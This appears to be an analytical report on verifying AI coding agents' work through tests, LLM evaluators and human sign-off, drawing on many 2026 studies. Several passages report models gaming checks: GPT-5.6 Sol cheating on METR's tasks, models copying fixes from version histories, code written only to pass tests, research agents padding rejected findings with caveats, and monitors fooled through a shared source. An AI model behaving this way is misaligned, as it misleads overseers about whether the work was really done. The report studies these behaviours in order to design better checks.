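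After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers per task, working separately, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. OpenAI has an interest in finding faulty tests, since they help to excuse its models' failures, but the engineers' count doesn't depend on the agents' count.

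Both benchmarks take their tests from old pull requests. The programmers wrote those tests to confirm one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. Most companies' test suites were written the same way, so a completion gate that reuses them may have the same problem. A gate has one advantage over a benchmark because it can show the worker the tests. A worker that can read the test for `get_annotation` will use that name, but it can also write code that does nothing except pass the tests.

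### Passing the check without doing the task

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

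| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts as failure (METR's usual rule)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Left out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Counts as success** | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Any cheating attempt that METR missed counts as a success in all three rows, including the lowest estimate. A completion gate that relies only on test results treats every successful exploit as finished work.

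METR says the rate of cheating can also depend on the instructions and the wording of the tasks, so a team can't assume that its own worker will cheat as often. It also can't rely on a false acceptance rate measured with an honest worker, because a worker trying to pass by any means may look for gaps in the tests that an honest one would hit only by accident.

A worker can also pass a check by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was working on. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's official fixes or task descriptions.

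Some models looked up the answers to SWE-bench Pro tasks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports a larger audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditing agent judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked the model's access to the version history and restricted its internet access, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

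If those figures are right, the model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve them, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks on its own. A new bug usually has no published fix to copy, so retrieval distorts benchmark scores more than it harms a gate in daily use.

Keeping the tests out of the worker's control is a simple precaution against tampering. For the login fix, the gate could run the tests from the main branch on a clean copy of the code, ignoring any changes the worker made to the tests. It could also keep a few tests hidden. These measures stop the worker from weakening a test, but code written to satisfy only the visible tests can still pass a small hidden set.

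### Tests that the worker writes

If the worker forgets about blank passwords, it may fix only the empty case and write a test for only that case. The test passes, and the worker concludes that the flaw is gone. More tests from the same session may not help, because the same misunderstanding shapes both the fix and the tests.

Many agents write such tests without being asked. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. The models' habits had little to do with their success:

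| Model | Tasks on which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | 97.6% | 63.4% |

Many of these files test very little. An assertion fails if a result differs from the expected value, while a print statement only displays the result. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. The other four models that regularly wrote test files also used more print statements than assertions. A file without assertions can run without an error even when the code gives wrong results, so an agent's report that its tests ran successfully is weak evidence of a fix.

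The researchers then changed the instructions. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 started doing so on 466 more tasks but solved 359 of 500, the same total as before, because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 others. When told not to write new tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer, and both used far fewer tokens. None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant, but Kimi's results are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 points, so they don't show that its tests were useless. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests.

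*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a separate session write the tests. This session receives the bug report and the original code but not the worker's fix. The system runs each new test on the original code and keeps it only if it fails. The worker then has up to five rounds to revise its fix but can't change the test.

Failing on the faulty code isn't enough, because a test with the wrong expectation also fails there. The researchers therefore counted a test as valid only if it also passed on the official fix. They used tests from several sources to guide the same worker, an agent running the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B:

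| Source of the test | Valid tests | Tasks the worker solved |
|---|---|---|
| **No test** | | 61.2% |
| **Qwen3.5-35B** | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| **Qwen3.5-35B after training to write tests** | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| **The benchmark's hidden tests** | | 69.4% |

The untrained Qwen model's tests made the worker perform worse, even though they came from a fresh context. A wrong test can reject a correct fix, which the worker then changes until it passes. *REAgent* (2026) argues that even imperfect generated tests can substantially improve coding agents' results. The table supports this only for tests above some level of quality, since they helped when 62.2% of them were valid and did harm when 22.2% were.

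The gains may also depend on the benchmark. When GPT-5.6 Sol received tests written by the same model, its success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the hidden tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suspect that Pro's tasks involve more separate behaviours than one generated test covers. Alternatively, GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen some of SWE-bench Verified's tasks during training, as earlier models had.

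For the login gate, the maintainer can run any new test on the old code, where it should fail, and on a deliberately incomplete fix, such as one that blocks empty passwords but lets blank ones through. If the test passes on the incomplete fix, it covers too little.

### Evaluators that audit the checks

LLM evaluators can find all three kinds of fault, though the evidence is much weaker for cheating. The judge used by Cao and colleagues found rule violations behind passing scores, and people confirmed 124 of the 131 cases they examined. Wei and colleagues found faults in OpenComputer's programs by investigating cases where a language model disagreed with the programs. For cheating, Cursor's auditing agent apparently found many copied fixes, but Hyrax gives no error rate for it.

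OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro provides the most direct comparison between agent reviewers and human engineers. The agents could open the project, run the tests and study failed attempts, which helped them distinguish missing requirements from those a programmer could infer from nearby code. Both groups reported the same broad kinds of fault, but the engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review.

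That difference matters for a gate because tests with low coverage let wrong work through. Both figures are probably too low, since the engineers and the agents reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A test that is too strict produces failures for someone to investigate, but a team that investigates only its gate's rejections will rarely find a test that is too lenient.

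## What human sign-off catches and what it lets through

Teams ask a person to sign off work like the login fix in the hope that a person will notice what the tests and the evaluator missed. How likely that is depends on what the person does before approving:

| What the approver does | What this could reveal | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads the code** | The fix blocks an empty password but not a single space | The application loads a different file |
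| **Runs the application** | A single space still opens an account | Code that works but that nobody else can follow |
| **Reads the evaluator's summary** | The criteria never mentioned the mobile app | Any fault the evaluator overlooked |
| **Clicks "approve"** | Nothing | Everything |

The GitHub record can look the same in all four cases. Most evidence about human review of agents' work comes from such records, and very little from experiments in which someone knew which work was wrong. We therefore know much less about the false acceptance rate of human sign-off than of LLM evaluators.

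### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. They counted the reviews in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). They then compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects that had both:

| | Agents, all these projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
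|---|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests** | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| **No recorded review** | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| **Only AI agents reviewed it** | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| **At least one person took part** | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The 61.4% figure depends heavily on the choice of projects. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' pull requests lacked a recorded review slightly less often than people's, and people took part about equally often in both kinds. In the remaining projects, 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, but those projects have no sample of human pull requests for comparison.

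The comments differed more. Some only steer an agent, for example by telling it to fix a formatting error. Steering made up 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests and 1.6% of their comments on other people's pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to fix a fault has usually noticed it, though Duma and colleagues don't count steering as review. The comments they do count include "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), which are not evidence of careful reading.

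They also count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because the records don't distinguish silent approval from no review. The 61.4% counted as unreviewed therefore includes any that a maintainer read in full but merged without commenting.

The account that opens a pull request often merges it too. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that this happened with 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's in the same collection. GitHub addresses this risk by not letting the person who asked Copilot for a change supply a required approval, but the rule only helps in projects that require approvals.

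Developers don't seem to need to know the code well to get a quick merge either. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 67.5% of the pull requests that people and AI wrote together came from developers without ownership of the code. These pull requests got approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. When people worked without AI, developers without ownership waited longer.

### More coverage, possibly less attention

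Projects have become less willing to merge agents' work without human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked 2,860 GitHub projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for people's pull requests, which had held steady at 14%.

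This count treats the developer who asked for the change as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The averages below cover the whole period and give every project equal weight, which is why the share without human review is higher than 12%:

| Who reviewed the merged pull request | Agents' | People's |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| **Only its author, or the developer who invoked the agent** | 40.1% | 21.5% |
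| **One other person** | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| **Several people** | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the developer who invoked it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' work gets independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent counts as a tool, that developer is reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. The second view is safer for a completion gate, because a developer who forgot blank passwords when writing the bug report will probably forget them again when reading the fix.

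How often agents' work goes unreviewed also depends on the type of change. Among projects that merged some work without review, nobody reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the unreviewed share was between 8% and 14% for every type. These percentages leave out projects that reviewed everything, so they don't describe agents' work in general.

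Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects focus review on changes that look risky. That is reasonable for most code, but tests are a bad place to skimp on review if a gate relies on them, because a faulty test that reviewers miss can let bad fixes pass for years.

Reviewers may also look less closely as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code. In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell over the period. The typical size of agents' pull requests didn't change, which suggests the work hadn't simply become easier.

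Size is a weak measure of difficulty. Reviewers might have learned which tasks to give an agent, in which case the later work would have deserved more approvals. The study didn't establish which pull requests were correct, so it can't distinguish justified trust from carelessness.

Agarwal and colleagues think this result conflicts with their own. The two are compatible if more pull requests get a reviewer while each reviewer does less. Figures from AI developers' public projects fit that explanation. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 points lower for those with such traces. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted work and to 46% for the rest.

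Comment counts are a rough measure of attention, and studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests get more comments than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than people's did. The results may differ because some counts include comments from bots.

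### What a merge or a rejection means

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why we can't assume that every rejection caught an error or that every merge was good work. For the study, two people independently read the history of 717 agent pull requests, all of which had at least one human comment and came from projects with at least 500 stars.

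Only 126 of the 353 rejected pull requests (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for workflow reasons, such as someone having already fixed the problem or the discussion having gone quiet. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason for rejection.

Of the 364 merged pull requests, 288 (79.1%) had no visible revision in response to a reviewer. In 28 cases the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer changed the code directly. The remaining 20 were unclear. When a reviewer repairs the code and merges it, the merge counts as a success for the agent even though its original work wasn't acceptable.

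Reviewers asked for or made changes in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues warn against comparing the agents on this basis, because the projects that use them have different review practices.

None of this gives an error rate for the reviewers. A project that turns down a duplicate fix hasn't made a false rejection, and a merge without revisions may mean that the code was good or that nobody found its faults.

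### What reviewers say they need

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Nearly two-thirds (64.9%) said they initially trust AI-written code less. They also described different standards for approving it:

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Most often enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour** | 41.0% | 23.8% |
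| **Most often enough to approve: I can reason through all critical cases** | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| **If part of the change remains uncertain: block it** | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| **If part of the change remains uncertain: ask for specific evidence** | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| **If part of the change remains uncertain: approve it and note the doubt** | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The lower trust in tests makes sense, since the same agent may have written both the code and the tests. Of the respondents, 20.5% said they rewrite some of the difficult logic themselves to check AI-written code, compared with 11.1% for code written by people.

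These answers are hard to reconcile with GitHub's records, where agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's. Some respondents may describe the review they would like to do rather than the review they do. The survey also asks about approving other contributors' work, while much of the agents' work on GitHub is merged by the same account that submitted it. People who volunteer for a survey on reviewing AI-written code may also be unusually careful.

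*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, examines when reviewers are willing to look at such work at all. Both papers report on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so they probably draw on the same survey and don't independently confirm each other. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, checks beyond the automated tests, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged.

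Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing. For the login fix, a worker could spare the maintainer some of this work by listing the passwords it tried and the files it did not change, but the maintainer would still have to check the list.

### Twice the work for each reviewer

The best evidence on review load comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

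By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved work without comment. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and a higher proportion were new features and bug fixes, so the count understates how much more there was to read.

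Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. There are two ways to read this:

- Quality held up. Better models made fewer mistakes, or automated reviewers caught the faults that busy people no longer looked for.
- People stopped catching faults, and nobody has found them yet. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and a login page that accepts a blank password can work normally for years.

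A flat revert rate can hide that a reviewer has become much less useful, if the worker improves at the same time. Suppose a worker goes from 70% right to 85% right, while its reviewer, who still rejects 10% of right work, goes from accepting 20% of wrong work to accepting 49%. The wrong share of accepted work stays just under 9%. And if output doubles while the revert rate stays the same, the number of bad changes doubles too.

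He et al. got almost the same estimate of AI's effect on output whether they counted all pull requests or only those that eventually merged. Reviewers evidently didn't start rejecting much more work, but we can't tell from the merge rate whether the code was good or the reviewers were tired.

Practitioners mostly expect the second problem. To explain the trends on GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. A common claim was that reviewers with too much to read look less deeply. One writer said that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review in a sprint is "skimming, not reading". The researchers present these claims as hypotheses for others to test.

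A company could test its own reviewers by putting a few changes with known faults into the review queue and counting how many they approve, while blocking those changes from reaching customers. This would measure the false acceptance rate directly, which reverts and merge rates can't do. Reviewers should know that the company does this, but not which changes it has planted.

### Experiments on human judgement

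A few controlled experiments come close to measuring what a reviewer catches. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. The label had no statistically clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

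Smaller studies found that authorship labels do affect review. Huang and colleagues told 37 students that a man, a woman or a machine had written a pull request, and the students accepted machine-labelled work slightly less often. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also describes, 28 participants were poor at recognising machine-written code on their own. Those who knew a model had written the code checked more and repaired it better.

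These results differ partly because the tasks differ. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject a revision may ignore the label, while someone who has to repair the code may treat it as a reason to look for faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a label could lose its effect once nearly every change carries it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a "created by AI" label would hardly help a reviewer decide where to look. The finding on complexity may be more useful, because a team can ask the worker to split a large change into smaller ones.

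A limited search found no controlled experiment that measured what share of the faults in agents' pull requests human reviewers catch, or that tested whether reviewers judge such work better or worse after reading an evaluator's verdict. The second gap is serious because many gates show the evaluator's summary to the person who signs off.

The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them properly. In a security experiment by Perry and colleagues (also summarised by Rahman and colleagues), 47 participants wrote code with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The experiment tested people writing code rather than approving it, but an approver could be misled in the same way.

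Records from GitHub can't show whether Copilot's reviews influence people's decisions to merge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined how quickly projects merged pull requests that Copilot had reviewed. Compared with a group without a Copilot review, the rate of merging was about 4% higher for pull requests written by people and 21.5% lower for those from bots. Copilot's comments may have influenced people, but the bots' work may also have been worse, and projects didn't choose at random which pull requests Copilot would review.

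People may be more or less easily swayed than the language models that Brown and colleagues misled with false notes. Until someone measures the difference, gate designers can take the same precaution with approvers as with evaluators and withhold earlier verdicts until the approver has written down their own. An evaluator's list of unchecked items is safer to show at the start, because it directs the approver's attention without recommending approval.

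### Experts as the only check

For some work no test exists, and a person's judgement is the main evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

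They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had chosen by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. This work would have passed a check that the code ran, but it took someone who knew the question to judge that the experiments didn't answer it.

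LLM evaluators also noticed many of the problems that the experts later raised. The agents had instructions to get reviews from another model session and from outside AI tools, and over dozens of rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A gate that required a favourable review would have stopped both papers before any expert spent time on them. A program that checked the page count would also have stopped them, since both papers broke the conference's technical rules.

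Two bad papers can't show how often experts or AI reviewers reject good work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have done just as well. The experts also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both biases but consider the papers clearly poor. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

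Experts disagree much more about work that is closer to the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again.

These two figures are compatible. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25. About half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted, so the second would reject 12 or 13 of the first's 25 acceptances. A gate that accepts only a small share of submissions can therefore look consistent overall even though many of its acceptances depend on who judged them. Software reviewers also vary. METR's maintainers rejected human patches that their own projects had merged.

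A second expert would make the verdict more reliable, but grading each agent's paper took experts days, so the study covers only two.

### Responsibility, and knowing what was wanted

Accountability would be one reason to keep people in the gate even if they caught no more errors than a good evaluator. An identifiable person has to answer for the decision and deal with its consequences. If the login flaw returns, a customer can ask the maintainer why the company shipped the fix. Nobody can question a model session that ended last month, or put it on call for when the page fails.

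In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of reviewers named unclear ownership among their main reasons to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for pull requests written by people. Projects have started to address ownership in their rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement, and half required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

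Some practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also believe that people review more carefully when they can't blame the AI. This is plausible but untested, and being responsible for the work doesn't give reviewers more time to check it. If a company doubles the number of pull requests per reviewer and changes nothing else, requiring a signature may do little more than establish whom to blame. Accountability is a better argument for sign-off when the approver has time to read the work and can refuse it without penalty.

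The other reason is that people know things nobody wrote down. Of the 158 survey respondents who explained why AI-written code is harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context, such as business rules, earlier technical decisions or undocumented constraints. The maintainer may know that the company will remove password logins next month, so even a perfect fix isn't worth merging. Neither tests nor an evaluator that has only the bug report can detect this.

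The rejections that Peralta and colleagues attributed to workflow offer some evidence that reviewers use this knowledge. Nearly a third of the rejected pull requests failed for reasons unrelated to whether the code worked, such as a duplicate or a newer change. An evaluator could catch some of these if it could search the project's other pull requests, but it would still miss a decision that the team made in a meeting.

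Reading the code also teaches the reader how the system works. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which shallow reviews leave developers with a weaker understanding of their own software, which makes their next reviews worse. They derived this cycle from what practitioners write and haven't tested it. If they are right, a team that replaces human reading with an evaluator would notice its weaker understanding only when something fails and nobody knows where to look.

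These benefits don't all require the same kind of sign-off. The maintainer may need only a minute with the title and the criteria to spot that a fix is no longer wanted, but has to read the code and try a few passwords to take responsibility for its security. Some practitioners therefore recommend reserving full human review for risky changes and letting programs approve the routine ones. Agents' changes to the tests that the gate uses belong with the risky changes, although projects that skip reviews skip them most often for test changes.

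In the completion record, next to the maintainer's name and the date, the team can note whether the maintainer read the code, ran the application or saw only the evaluator's summary. If the flaw comes back, the team can then tell whether the maintainer checked the work and missed it or relied on the summary.

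## How errors combine across stages and retries

A person who signs off a fix usually sees it after the tests and the evaluator have passed it. To work out how often wrong work gets through all three, start with a single gate:

Pr(wrong work delivered) = Pr(wrong) × Pr(accepted | wrong).

The bar means "given that", so the last factor is the gate's false acceptance rate. For the worker and gate in the first section, the result is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6% of all tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the false acceptance rate on the worker's own mistakes.

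In a chain, every stage adds a factor. If *T*, *E* and *P* mean that the tests, the evaluator and the person accept the work, then

Pr(wrong work delivered) = Pr(wrong) × Pr(*T* | wrong) × Pr(*E* | wrong, *T*) × Pr(*P* | wrong, *T*, *E*).

The probability that wrong work passes the tests, the evaluator and the human reviewer is the product of three false acceptance rates. The evaluator's rate is for wrong work that has passed the tests, and the reviewer's is for wrong work that has passed both the tests and the evaluator. A team that measured each stage separately can multiply its rates only if each stays the same on the wrong work that earlier stages let through.

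### Why the rates rise along the chain

The rates usually don't stay the same, because the tests remove the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones. Take 1,000 wrong fixes, half with blatant faults and half with subtle ones:

| Stage | Accepts blatant faults | Accepts subtle faults | Accepts on average | Wrong fixes left if the averages multiply | Wrong fixes actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
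| **Tests** | 10% | 70% | 40% | 400 | 400 |
| **Evaluator** | 5% | 35% | 20% | 80 | 125 |
| **Person** | 10% | 50% | 30% | 24 | 62 |

The tests pass 50 blatant faults and 350 subtle ones. The evaluator therefore sees mostly subtle faults and accepts 31% of them all, above its average of 20%. The human reviewer sees almost only subtle faults and accepts 49%. Although no stage influences another, the three together let through more than two and a half times as many wrong fixes as expected from their average acceptance rates.

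Shared evidence makes this worse. If the worker relied on an outdated document and the evaluator reads the same document, both will get the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zanolini on AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors used a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

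A later stage can also do better than its average if it checks evidence that the earlier stages didn't. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. An evaluator that reads this evidence may catch mistakes that the worker's own tests can't.

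The maintainer of the login code can measure the combined rate by running every stage on the same known bad fixes, even after one stage rejects a fix. Without that measurement, the maintainer can safely assume only that the chain accepts at most 20% of wrong work in the example, the rate for its strictest stage alone.

### Right work lost on the way

A chain rejects correct work if any stage rejects it. If the tests reject 5% of correct work, the evaluator 10% and the human reviewer 10%, all independently, then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77% gets through and the chain's false rejection rate is 23%. The rate is lower if the stages tend to reject the same correct work. It always lies between the largest single rate (10%) and the sum of all three (25%).

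With the usual 70 right and 30 wrong fixes, this chain delivers about 54 right fixes and 2 wrong ones, and sends back 16 right ones. About 3.3% of the delivered work is wrong, whereas multiplying the average rates would give 1.3%.

Rejecting correct work matters most when the worker gets only one attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed stored attempts by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. One unfiltered attempt per issue solved 32.5% of issues. When an LLM verifier filtered the patches, the figure fell to 25.1%, so the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct patches. These figures don't measure the benefit of blocking wrong patches, and for a security fix that benefit could easily justify the loss.

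### Retrying until something passes

Most gates send rejected work back, which recovers some of these losses but also gives wrong work more chances to pass. Suppose half of a worker's tasks are easy and half are hard. Each attempt has a 90% chance of being right on an easy task and a 10% chance on a hard one. The gate accepts 90% of right work and 20% of wrong work. The worker tries again after each rejection, and all attempts are independent.

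For a single task, let *c* be the chance that an attempt is right and the gate accepts it, and *s* the chance that the gate accepts an attempt at all. Iyengar gives the probability of delivering a right result within *N* attempts as

(*c* / *s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and *c*/*s* is the chance that a passing attempt is correct. More attempts raise only the first chance. The second stays at 98% (0.81/0.83) on an easy task and 33% (0.09/0.27) on a hard one.

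| Attempts allowed | Tasks accepted | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 55% | 45% | 10% | 18% |
| **2** | 72% | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| **3** | 80% | 59% | 22% | 27% |
| **5** | 90% | 62% | 28% | 31% |
| **No limit** | 100% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

The gate doesn't get worse at judging individual attempts, but after the first round it has accepted most of the easy tasks, and four out of five of the remaining tasks are hard. Each further attempt at a hard task is twice as likely to end in a false acceptance as in a correct one, so retrying a hard task until something is accepted usually produces a wrong answer. Of the work that the gate accepts on the second attempt, 40% is wrong, and on the third attempt, 57% is. If the worker instead had a 50% chance of getting any task right on each attempt, the wrong share would stay at 18%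 no matter how many times it tried.

Real tasks differ this much in difficulty. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 went unsolved by all 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined. On a set of 128 maths problems, the small model Llama-3-8B was right in 27% of its attempts. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

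The example assumes that the gate is equally lenient on easy and hard tasks. Iyengar found that the patch verifier was more lenient on easy issues, which would reduce the effect. If the gate accepted only 10% of wrong work on the hard tasks, unlimited retries would end with 26% of the work wrong instead of 35%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how many attempts are worth making. Their models wrote 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the gate and a much larger test suite to check which solutions were right. A delivered solution earned one point if it was right and lost points if it was wrong. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. When the penalty was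 high enough, the best limit was zero.

The worked example follows the same pattern. If a wrong delivery costs as much as a right one earns, the best limit is two attempts. If it costs twice as much, the best limit is one, and if it costs more than four and a half times as much, the team does better without the worker. Stroebl and colleagues used older models that received no feedback between attempts, so their exact limits may not suit a current coding agent.

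A stronger worker finds fewer tasks hard, but its mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Both findings can be true because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. A team that switches to a better model should remeasure the gate's false acceptance rate.

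### Retries with feedback

A worker that reads the reasons for a rejection doesn't make independent attempts. It may learn to do the task, or only learn what the evaluator likes. The table changes one assumption at a time and again allows unlimited retries:

| After the first rejection | Hard tasks delivered wrong | All tasks delivered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changes** | 67% | 35% |
| **The worker gets hard tasks right half the time** | 31% | 17% |
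| **The gate accepts half of the worker's wrong attempts** | 79% | 41% |

Useful feedback lowers the wrong share to slightly below the 18% of a single attempt, and every task still gets finished. A worker that learns to satisfy the evaluator without fixing the error does more harm than one that learns nothing. For example, it might respond to "blank passwords still work" by adding a comment that another part of the system handles them. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents similarly answered critical reviews by adding caveats to the same findings.

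In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 cases, usually by planning again or retrying. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old one. Retries may still work in other runs, since a collection of failures would probably exclude any run that a retry rescued. But the finding suggests checking whether the agent has given up the mistaken belief. Starting over may not help either, since in 56 of the 95 runs the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, which a restart would repeat.

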